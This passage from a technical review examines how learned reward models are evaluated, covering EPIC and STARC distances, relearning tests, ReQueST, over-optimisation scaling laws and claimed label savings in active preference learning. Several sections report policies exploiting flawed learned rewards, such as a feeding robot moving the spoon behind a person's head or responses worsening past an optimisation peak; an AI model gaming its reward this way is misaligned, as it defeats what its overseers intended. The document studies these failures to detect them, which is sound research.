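$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the averages in the brackets cancel it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

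$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

With a single choice, there is no shaping to remove. If the coverage distribution matches the frequencies in the robot's data, the correlation is 0.992 and the distance is 0.06. If it gives the three routes equal weight, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes the behaviour the optimised policy will choose.

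This dependence also appears in the guarantee. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, the regret under R_A of following π_B is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

K must be large enough that neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. A policy that always takes a route making up 0.1% of that distribution requires K to be at least 1,000, so even a small distance allows a large regret.

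Gleave and colleagues tried EPIC on the maze that Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward using three coverage distributions, and trained new policies on each learned reward in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved. All the labels were synthetic. The returns are averages over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

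| Reward function | Distance, random runs | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
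| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four rewards learned from data, a small distance from the true reward in the original maze predicted a good return in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, Mirage, to make this distance measure fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Random runs rarely reach that spot and expert runs almost never do, so the distance computed from either kind of run was very small. Runs that mixed expert and random actions revealed the difference, because the expert policy often took the agent round the wall and the random actions then made it wander.

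Calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes is feasible only in small environments. Larger environments require an approximation from sampled transitions. Approximating EPIC takes much less computation than reinforcement learning, and in one simple task a rough approximation took 17 seconds.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC's guarantee is weaker than it looks because it depends on the size of the reward function instead of the range of returns that policies can earn. If the coverage distribution includes physically impossible steps, two reward functions could assign the same enormous values to those steps and opposite values to every possible step. Their correlation would be close to 1, but the best policy for one would be the worst for the other.

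STARC metrics (short for standardised reward comparison) avoid this by using the environment's dynamics. One version first converts each reward to

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where S′ is a next state that can actually follow action a, and V^π is the expected return under some fixed policy, such as random actions. This removes shaping and also any differences on impossible steps. The method then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance d between them. For a finite environment, there are positive constants L and U such that

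$$L\,d\le \text{worst-case regret}\le U\,d$$

Worst-case regret here is the largest loss in true return, as a share of the full range of true returns, from switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward. It is low if and only if the distance is small. EPIC provides no lower bound on regret, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could provide one for arbitrary environments, because in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero.

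Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for this version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. Changing the measures of size and distance used in STARC raised its correlation to 0.873. The results were less precise in a continuous task with a simulated arm. The true reward and a shaped copy have a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 because sampling noise only increases it. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a reversed one.

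Using the dynamics can also hide differences that matter in a new environment. In the earlier locked-door example, the two rewards differ only on a step that is impossible in training, so their STARC distance under the training dynamics is zero. Researchers can recalculate the distance with the new environment's dynamics, but only if they know what will change. EPIC could detect the difference in advance if its coverage distribution included a step through the door.

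### Regret after optimisation

Training a policy on the learned reward can reveal errors that a random sample misses, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) compared this test with held-out accuracy on three simulated robot tasks. They fitted each task's reward model to 52,326 synthetic comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning three times on the learned reward and three times on the true one.

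| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

A low success rate could mean that reinforcement learning failed to optimise a good reward. To check, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score the policies trained on it and those trained on the true reward. On the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 and the one trained on the true reward scored 124. The policy trained on the learned reward also scored higher on the other tasks. Reinforcement learning had therefore found behaviour that scored higher under the learned reward than the correct behaviour did, so the problem was in the learned reward.

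The cause was causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the training data. In nearly all the feeding runs, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving it backwards along one axis brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to score the spoon's signed position along that axis instead of its distance to the mouth. It correctly ranked feeding above spilling food, but scored moving the spoon behind the person's head even higher. In the reaching task, high arm speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the optimised arm folded up and spun.

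Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't solve the feeding problem, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward. Missing inputs also caused failures. When the reward model for feeding had no information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited information. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place sharply improved performance.

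Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a reward model. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. Simulated labelling errors often made the policies much worse while accuracy stayed high. Models fitted to noisy labels were closer to the true reward than models fitted to clean labels when EPIC's coverage distribution was the reward models' training transitions, but further away when it was the transitions from the optimised policies.

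Regret after optimisation can also miss errors in the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is available, the policy chooses it and regret is zero. If A becomes unreachable, the policy chooses C, the person's least favourite outcome.

### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

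The reward model and the policy normally train together, so new labels can correct an error once the policy starts to exploit it. The final policy may therefore behave well even if a new policy trained from scratch on the final reward model would not. Both AIRL rewards in the maze experiment had this problem. The policies trained alongside them earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7.

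In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied these relearning failures in rewards learned from comparisons. They trained a simulated HalfCheetah with synthetic labels, froze the reward model, and used it to train new policies with different random starting weights. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same. Each setting had ten reward-learning runs and five new policies per run.

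More practice improved the original policy but made new policies trained on the learned reward worse. With eight million total steps of practice, the clips the oracle labelled mostly showed good running, whereas with one million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained mainly on good running gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts with random movements and can improve only if the reward distinguishes the slightly better ones. A researcher who tested only the original policy would therefore have chosen the setting with the least reusable reward.

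A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely left that room, so few labels covered the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes gave very high scores there by chance. Some new policies trained on these networks led the agent to those high-scoring areas and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks lowered the chance scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly changed the original policies' performance, so the usual evaluation would have shown no benefit.

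Both environments were simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale. In the grid, more practice between labels did not significantly worsen relearning. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), rewards corrected with human-style feedback mostly trained new policies successfully. Training for longer than in the original run improved the policy in a pandemic-control task but made it worse in a glucose-monitoring task. A relearning test should therefore include longer training as well as new random seeds.

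A relearning failure does no harm if developers only want the policy they already have, because they can discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues reply that such a method learns a policy from preferences and should not be described as learning a reward function. The distinction matters to anyone who plans to reuse the reward with a new network, a better algorithm or another robot.

### ReQueST and a shifted starting point

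ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), the method that Reddy and colleagues tested on the unit-square task, starts with a model of the environment, including which states are realistic and how actions change them. It uses this model to construct the imaginary trajectories that the user labels. Each one maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

The first term is an acquisition function. The second is larger for trajectories that are more likely under the environment model, and λ sets how much weight realism gets. ReQueST uses four acquisition functions and generates one trajectory with each before refitting the reward model.

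| The query maximises | Purpose | Where the queries ended up in the robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble of reward networks | Find labels that are likely to change the model | The edges of the goal and the trap |
| Predicted reward | Find behaviour with wrongly high scores | First the far corner, later inside the goal |
| Negative predicted reward | Find more examples of danger | Inside the trap |
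| Distance from trajectories already labelled | Cover a wide range of situations | The corners of the square |

The baselines wrongly rewarded movement past the goal. ReQueST's reward model did the same at first, because the initial demonstrations ran up and to the right into the goal. Queries that maximised predicted reward corrected this error. ReQueST showed the user imaginary positions in the far corner, the user labelled them neutral, and the model stopped predicting reward there before the robot had acted on the error.

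Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that could query only real trajectories from the training environment. One baseline followed the current learned reward, and the other acted at random. In the robot task, the starting point differed between training and testing. In a digit-recognition task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. A car-racing game, in which the program saw only images, had the same starting states in training and testing.

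ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines. In the robot task, its reward model recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models recognised no unsafe states, and their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time and never completed the task.

This is strong evidence that labels need to cover the situations in which the agent will act. It is weaker evidence for ReQueST's way of choosing questions, because the baselines had little chance of succeeding. The baselines' robot started far from the trap and almost never reached it, while ReQueST could query any position in the square. In the digit task, the baselines used only the digits 5 to 9, but the model that generated ReQueST's images had been trained on all ten digits, including those in the test. When there was no shift in these two tasks, ReQueST did no better than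 the baselines, or did worse.

A separate experiment compared ReQueST with a baseline that used the same environment model but picked queries at random. ReQueST needed fewer queries in the robot and digit tasks and performed significantly better in the racing game, so choosing the queries helped. The most important acquisition function depended on the task. Removing the disagreement queries hurt results in the robot and digit tasks, while removing the search for unsafe states hurt most in the racing game, where such states are rare unless the program searches for them.

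The best level of realism varied by task too. The robot task worked only with λ = 0, which let a query jump from the start to any point in a single impossible step. In the racing game, forcing queries to follow the learned dynamics worked best. Simulated users provided all the labels, and each result came from three random seeds. A person might find an impossible jump harder to judge than a simulated user would, although Rahtz and colleagues' later study with contractors showed that people can label imagined behaviour in a 3D world.

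A test in one new environment covers only the change that the researchers chose. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid-task reward model that relied on irrelevant features. Adding a second goal block distorted the model's rewards, but a policy trained on them was still good. The paper then describes an environment containing an object that destroys the goal. There, the same model would reward the agent for going to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward. Testing several kinds of change separately, such as new starting points, layouts and dynamics, makes it less likely that a flawed reward model will pass by luck.

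Researchers should also train a policy on the true reward in each new environment. In the changed maze, the return of a policy trained this way fell from −5.2 to −6.6, so part of any drop in return there is due to a harder task rather than a worse learned reward.

### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

For language models, the unfamiliar situations usually come from training itself. Measuring over-optimisation directly would take human judgements at many stages of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the oracle. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies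 against the proxies, with reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the initial model. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed

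$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly errors in the proxy overtake it. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it equals 1.25. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Taking more samples than that makes the chosen responses worse. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

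The three-route example shows why more sampling can do harm. If the initial policy takes the rare route 0.1% of the time, a single sample will almost never take it. With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and the reward model then selects it.

Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Using four times as many labels brought a substantial gain, but training four times on the same labels brought none. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Penalising the policy for moving away from the initial model had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the gold score available at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

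They also found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out data were about equally robust, whatever their size and number of labels. Held-out performance was thus more informative here than in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks. One difference is that all the proxies learned from responses sampled from a policy like the one being optimised. But the gold model and the proxies had the same architecture, so they may share mistakes that people would notice.

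Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, based on a model in which responses have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence and p the chance that a response in the data is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the initial policy is at most

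$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With σ = 1, p = 0.001 and 3,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 1.9 and the maximum gain about 2.0. With 300,000, they are about 6.4 and 3.6. Allowing a divergence above the logarithm doesn't raise the bound but leaves more room to exploit errors. The right amount of optimisation therefore grows slowly with the number of labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose almost linearly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two fitted almost equally well. The square-root formula fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses,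 and did not include human preferences or policy training.

### Rewards implied by direct preference optimisation

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

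A policy trained with DPO also defines a reward implicitly. Up to a constant for each prompt x, the reward of response y is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π_ref is the initial model. If training has made a response four times as likely and β = 0.1, its implied reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. Developers can use these scores to rank new responses without training a separate reward model.

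*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the rewards implied by direct preference optimization with those of explicit reward models. The two fitted the training comparisons about equally well, but across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implied rewards' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. This favours an explicit reward model for labelling new kinds of responses. But the study measured accuracy on comparisons, so it doesn't establish how much better a policy trained with the explicit model would be.

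### Do benchmarks predict results after training?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, which is a held-out accuracy test with carefully selected responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by using new prompts written by people and, for most questions, requiring the reward model to pick the one good response out of four. Guessing on these questions gives 25% accuracy, compared with 50% in a pairwise test. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

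Malik and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in use. The scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks from responses that an unchanged policy has already generated. They were less reliable for predicting the results of training with PPO, which changes the policy's responses as it goes. A good score was necessary for good PPO results but not sufficient, and reward models built from a different base model than the policy could do badly despite high scores.

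A benchmark is therefore most useful for ruling out weak reward models. To choose among the rest, developers can briefly train a model with each one, collect responses at several distances from the initial model, and have people compare the responses without knowing which reward model was used. If the learned reward keeps rising while people's ratings level off or fall, training has passed the point where that reward model is reliable.

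## Calculating and checking a claimed saving in labels

To calculate a saving in labels, pick a level of performance ℓ, find how many labels each method needs to reach it, and divide:

$$G(\ell)=\frac{N_{\text{baseline}}(\ell)}{N_{\text{method}}(\ell)}$$

Suppose a baseline needs 8,000 labels to reach a 70% win rate and a new method needs 2,000, a fourfold gain. Suppose also that, in the same experiment, the baseline needs 40,000 labels to reach 75% and the new method needs 20,000, a twofold gain. The twofold gain saves more labels (20,000 instead of 6,000) and, at four seconds per label, more answering time (about 22 hours instead of 7). A ratio therefore means little without the win rate at which it was measured. Researchers can avoid picking a flattering win rate by choosing it before they see the results, or by plotting the gain at every win rate that both methods reached.

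Some papers give the share of labels saved instead. If a method saves a fraction f of the labels, its gain is 1/(1 − f). A saving of 33% is a 1.5-fold gain, 68% is about 3.1-fold and 90% is tenfold.

Small errors in measured performance can cause large errors in the ratio, because learning curves flatten. In the example, the baseline's win rate rises by only 5 points while its labels increase fivefold. If the win rate rises evenly with the logarithm of the number of labels, an error of 2 points changes the baseline's estimated label count by a factor of 5^(2/5), or about 1.9. The fourfold gain at 70% could then be from about 2.1-fold to 7.6-fold.

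### What to hold equal or disclose

The ratio measures the effect of better questions only if the two methods are otherwise identical. The paper should describe any other differences.

| Item | What to check | How it can distort the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether it learns offline from fixed responses, learns online from random questions, or chooses its questions in another way | With an offline baseline, the benefit of labelling fresh responses can look like a benefit of better questions |
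| Tuning | How many settings the researchers tried for each method, and on what data | More trials give a method more chances of a lucky score |
| Pretraining data | The starting model, and any existing reward model that helps to choose questions | The labels that trained an existing reward model are missing from the count |
| Candidate responses | How many there are per prompt, and which models wrote them | A larger or more varied pool can supply better training examples as well as better questions |
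| Compute | Time spent generating responses, scoring pairs and training | The saving in labels may cost more in machine time than it is worth |
| Runs and intervals | The number of independent training runs, and a confidence interval for the ratio | One failed run can create or hide a gain |

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) gives an example of the last problem. It reports training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to give harmless responses, with a small reward model as the judge. Three runs with actively chosen questions had an average win rate of 96.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Three runs with random questions averaged 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Those figures would fit two random runs at about 96% and one at about 29%. If so, a researcher who ran each method once would have had a two-in-three chance of finding almost no difference, and a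 one-in-three chance of finding that active selection was nearly 70 points better.

Researchers can put an interval around the ratio by resampling their training runs and test prompts with replacement, recalculating the ratio each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Three runs per method are too few for a reliable interval, though they may be enough to show that training sometimes fails. Runs that never reach the chosen level have to stay in the analysis, because leaving them out makes an unreliable method look efficient.

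### Four algorithms behind a tenfold gain

The largest claimed gain for language models is the one by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose method matched 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, and measured each trained model's win rate against it on 1,000 new prompts. Labels arrived in batches of 64. They compared four algorithms:

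| Algorithm | Responses that receive labels | When the models update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the latest model | After every 400 batches (25,600 labels), retraining from the starting point on all labels so far |
| Online RLHF | Two picked at random from 16 by the current model | After every batch |
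| Information-directed exploration | The most informative two of 16 by the current model | After every batch |

The last algorithm needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues attach 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model. One network in each pair has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on the labels. Adding a pair's outputs to the main prediction gives one plausible reward function, so the pairs give 100 in all. Where there are labels, the trained networks can learn to compensate for the random ones, and the 100 predictions become similar. Elsewhere the random networks keep the predictions different, so they are less likely than those of an ordinary ensemble to extrapolate in the same way. The pairs add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

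For each prompt, the current model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The program requests a label for the pair on which the 100 reward functions disagree most, as measured by the disagreement score described earlier. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the reward functions disagreed least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most on "positive" and "Neutral."

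The online algorithms also needed a change unrelated to choosing questions. The policy learns from a signal equal to the predicted probability that one response beats another, minus one half. A response with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.2, and the other response gets −0.2. With this rule alone, performance eventually collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, for example, the signals would be 0.25 and −0.15. The nudge gave better results than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model.

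### Separating online training from the choice of questions

The tenfold gain compares information-directed exploration with offline RLHF, so it combines two improvements. The ratio splits into two factors at any given level of performance:

$$\frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{chosen}}}=\frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{online, random}}}\times\frac{N_{\text{online, random}}}{N_{\text{chosen}}}$$

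If online RLHF with random pairs needed 50,000 labels to reach the level that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, online training would account for a fourfold gain and the choice of questions for the remaining factor of 2.5. If it needed 25,000, the factors would be 8 and 1.25. Asghari and colleagues plot separate curves for the four algorithms and conclude that online learning and exploration both bring enormous gains, but they state a ratio only for their combined effect.

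The factor for the choice of questions would mostly isolate the effect of that choice, because the two online algorithms train their policies in almost the same way. The exploring version has a larger network on top of its reward model, but Asghari and colleagues report that a larger network did not help the other algorithms. The factor for online training combines the effect of fresh responses with the effects of the nudge, the 16 responses per prompt, and policy updates that contrast the response predicted to have the highest reward with the one predicted to have the lowest. It also includes the effect of training the policy on 64 further prompts, which need no labels, after each labelled batch.

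This extra practice uses more computation per label. According to the published description, the online algorithms generate about 32 responses for every label, and offline RLHF generates about four. The totals for a whole run are closer, at about 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels online and about 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels offline. The method therefore doesn't seem to have saved labels by generating far more text, although scoring 120 pairs with 100 reward functions adds some computation.

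Offline RLHF is also a weak baseline. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic retraining was already known to improve on it, so a developer who already collects labels in rounds should expect less than a tenfold saving. Compared with offline RLHF, though, the saving in their experiment was more than tenfold, because offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to match the new method at 20,000.

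Nobody outside the company can easily check the result. The prompts are internal, and the paper says it does not aim to give enough detail to reproduce the work. Asghari and colleagues developed all four algorithms by trial and error, but they don't report how much effort went into each, the number of training runs or confidence intervals. The same reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, supplied the labels and judged the results. All four algorithms had this advantage, but those that keep collecting labels on their newest responses may learn that model's quirks faster. The simulated choices also exactly followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the algorithms assume.

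### Testing the thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion. A billion labels is 5,000 times the largest number they tested offline. The million is itself an extrapolation, since there were only 200,000 training prompts. They fitted the same type of curve to both methods,

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

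where w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses disappear.

The projected gain depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two exponents. The calculation below does not appear in the paper but follows from its formula. Let the new method have parameters a₁ and b₁ and offline RLHF have a₀ and b₀. If the new method uses n labels, offline RLHF reaches the same win rate with n₀ labels when

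$$\left(\frac{n_0}{a_0}\right)^{-b_0}=\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{-b_1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_0=a_0\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{b_1}{b_0}$$

The gain n₀/n is therefore proportional to n^(ρ−1). If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 labels, then

$$G(n)=10\left(\frac{n}{20{,}000}\right)^{\rho-1}$$

A million is 50 times 20,000, so a thousandfold gain requires 50^(ρ−1) = 100. This gives ρ = 1 + ln 100/ln 50, or about 2.2. The table shows the projection for other ratios.

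| Ratio of exponents, ρ | Gain at 1 million labels | Equivalent offline labels | Where the fitted curves cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 million | Never |
| 1.5 | About 70 | 70 million | About 200 labels |
| 1.8 | About 230 | 230 million | About 1,100 labels |
| 2.2 | About 1,000 | 1 billion | About 2,800 labels |

The last column can be used to check the ratio within the range of the data. If the gain grows quickly above 20,000 labels, it must also shrink quickly below 20,000. With a ratio of 2.2, the fitted curves cross at about 2,800 labels, and offline RLHF does better below that point. If the new method is clearly ahead at 2,000 labels in the measured curves, a ratio of 2.2 does not fit the whole range.

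Small measurement errors change the ratio a lot. Suppose offline RLHF had a win rate of 65% with 20,000 labels and 70% with 200,000. Its exponent would be log₁₀(0.35/0.30), or 0.067. With a ratio of 2.2, the new method would reach about 83% with a million labels, and offline RLHF would need a billion to match it. If the offline win rate at 20,000 labels was really 64%, the offline exponent would rise to 0.079, the ratio would fall to about 1.84, and the projected gain would fall from a factor of 1,000 to about 270. An error of one point is plausible with 1,000 test prompts and an unknown number of training runs.

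The formula also assumes that both fitted curves approach a 100% win rate, which implies that offline RLHF can match any result with enough labels. If offline RLHF levels off at 75%, no number of labels will take it to 80%, and the gain at that win rate is infinite. If the new method levels off first, the gain will be smaller than projected. The offline data end at about the win rate the new method reaches with 20,000 labels, so they provide no direct evidence about gains at higher win rates.

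A projected ratio of this size also has little practical meaning. At four seconds per answer, a billion comparisons would take more than a million hours, and nobody would collect them to match the new method. A developer would find it more useful to know the win rate each method reaches with an affordable number of labels.

### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

Other studies have compared active and random selection directly, some of them using human labels. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, collected for earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues. The learner chose from a pool of almost 93,000 comparisons and received the recorded human answer to each one it picked.

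Choosing comparisons by mutual information alone was no better than choosing them at random. The pool contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and the learner picked a whole batch before updating, so it often chose several comparisons about the same post. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. BAL-PM, the method Melo and colleagues propose, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen, as measured by the language model's representation of the text.

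BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices on held-out Reddit posts equally well, so random selection needed 1.5 times as many. On news articles, which were not in the training data, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer, so random selection needed 3.1 times as many. The saving on Reddit was between 31% and 33% with underlying language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

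The curves for Reddit were very flat, with the log-likelihood of people's answers rising only from roughly −0.63 to −0.61. This means the typical probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice rose from about 0.53 to 0.54. A third fewer labels is a real saving for someone who wants that particular log-likelihood, but the reward models being compared were almost equally good. Melo and colleagues did not train policies on these models.

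In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain for reward models with a very different set-up. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A learner chose two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen model judged which was better. Reward models trained on 40,000 of these comparisons matched the score other methods reached with the full set of about 60,000, again a saving of about 1.5-fold. Random selection also performed well, and the team concludes that variety matters more for training a reward model than a large difference in quality.

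Even this modest gain is uncertain. In the main comparison, DeltaUCB, one of the two new selection methods, raised the RewardBench 2 score by 33.9 points, while random selection raised it by 27.8. In a separate stability test with five random seeds, DeltaUCB's average improvement was only 28.2 points. The two tests may have used different settings, but if the settings were the same, most of DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection came from a lucky run.

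Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, look for comparisons that cover a wide range of responses and have moderate differences in reward. They estimate the information in each comparison from the last layer of the reward model, which takes little computation. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling considerably more efficient. The abstract gives no figure for the gain, so we can't calculate a ratio to compare with the others.

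### Choosing comparisons to train the policy directly

Melikidze and colleagues report a much larger gain for policies trained with DPO, which needed one-sixth of the data. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by their new methods outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones, a 6- to 12-fold saving in labels. They evaluated the policies on four public benchmarks that cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality, so they did not rely on the judge that supplied the labels to measure the result.

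Both of the new methods achieve this by looking for a pair with a large difference in quality, rather than asking about what the learner is least sure of. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could most convincingly beat the other, given the uncertainty in the reward estimates. DRTS draws a plausible reward for every response and takes the response with the highest, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. The table compares them with other ways of choosing pairs. The judge's scores run from 1 to 5, and the improvement is the average over the four benchmarks, in percentage points.

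| Selection method | Score of preferred responses | Score of rejected responses | Improvement after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 32B against Qwen 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair did worse than choosing at random, although for reward models it did slightly better. Small, older models gave erratic responses, so uncertainty was often high for pairs containing them, and the learner kept selecting those pairs. The label on such a pair may reveal a lot about the reward, but DPO also trains the policy to produce the preferred response, and in these pairs even that response was mediocre.

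The method in the last row uses no labels. It assumes that a large Qwen model's response is better than a small one's. It gave the best average result with DPO, so a policy can gain a great deal from contrasting good and bad responses without anybody judging them. The new methods save no labels compared with this baseline. But the baseline depends on having a suitable family of models. It also did much worse than random selection for training reward models, and its results fell sharply with two alternatives to DPO.

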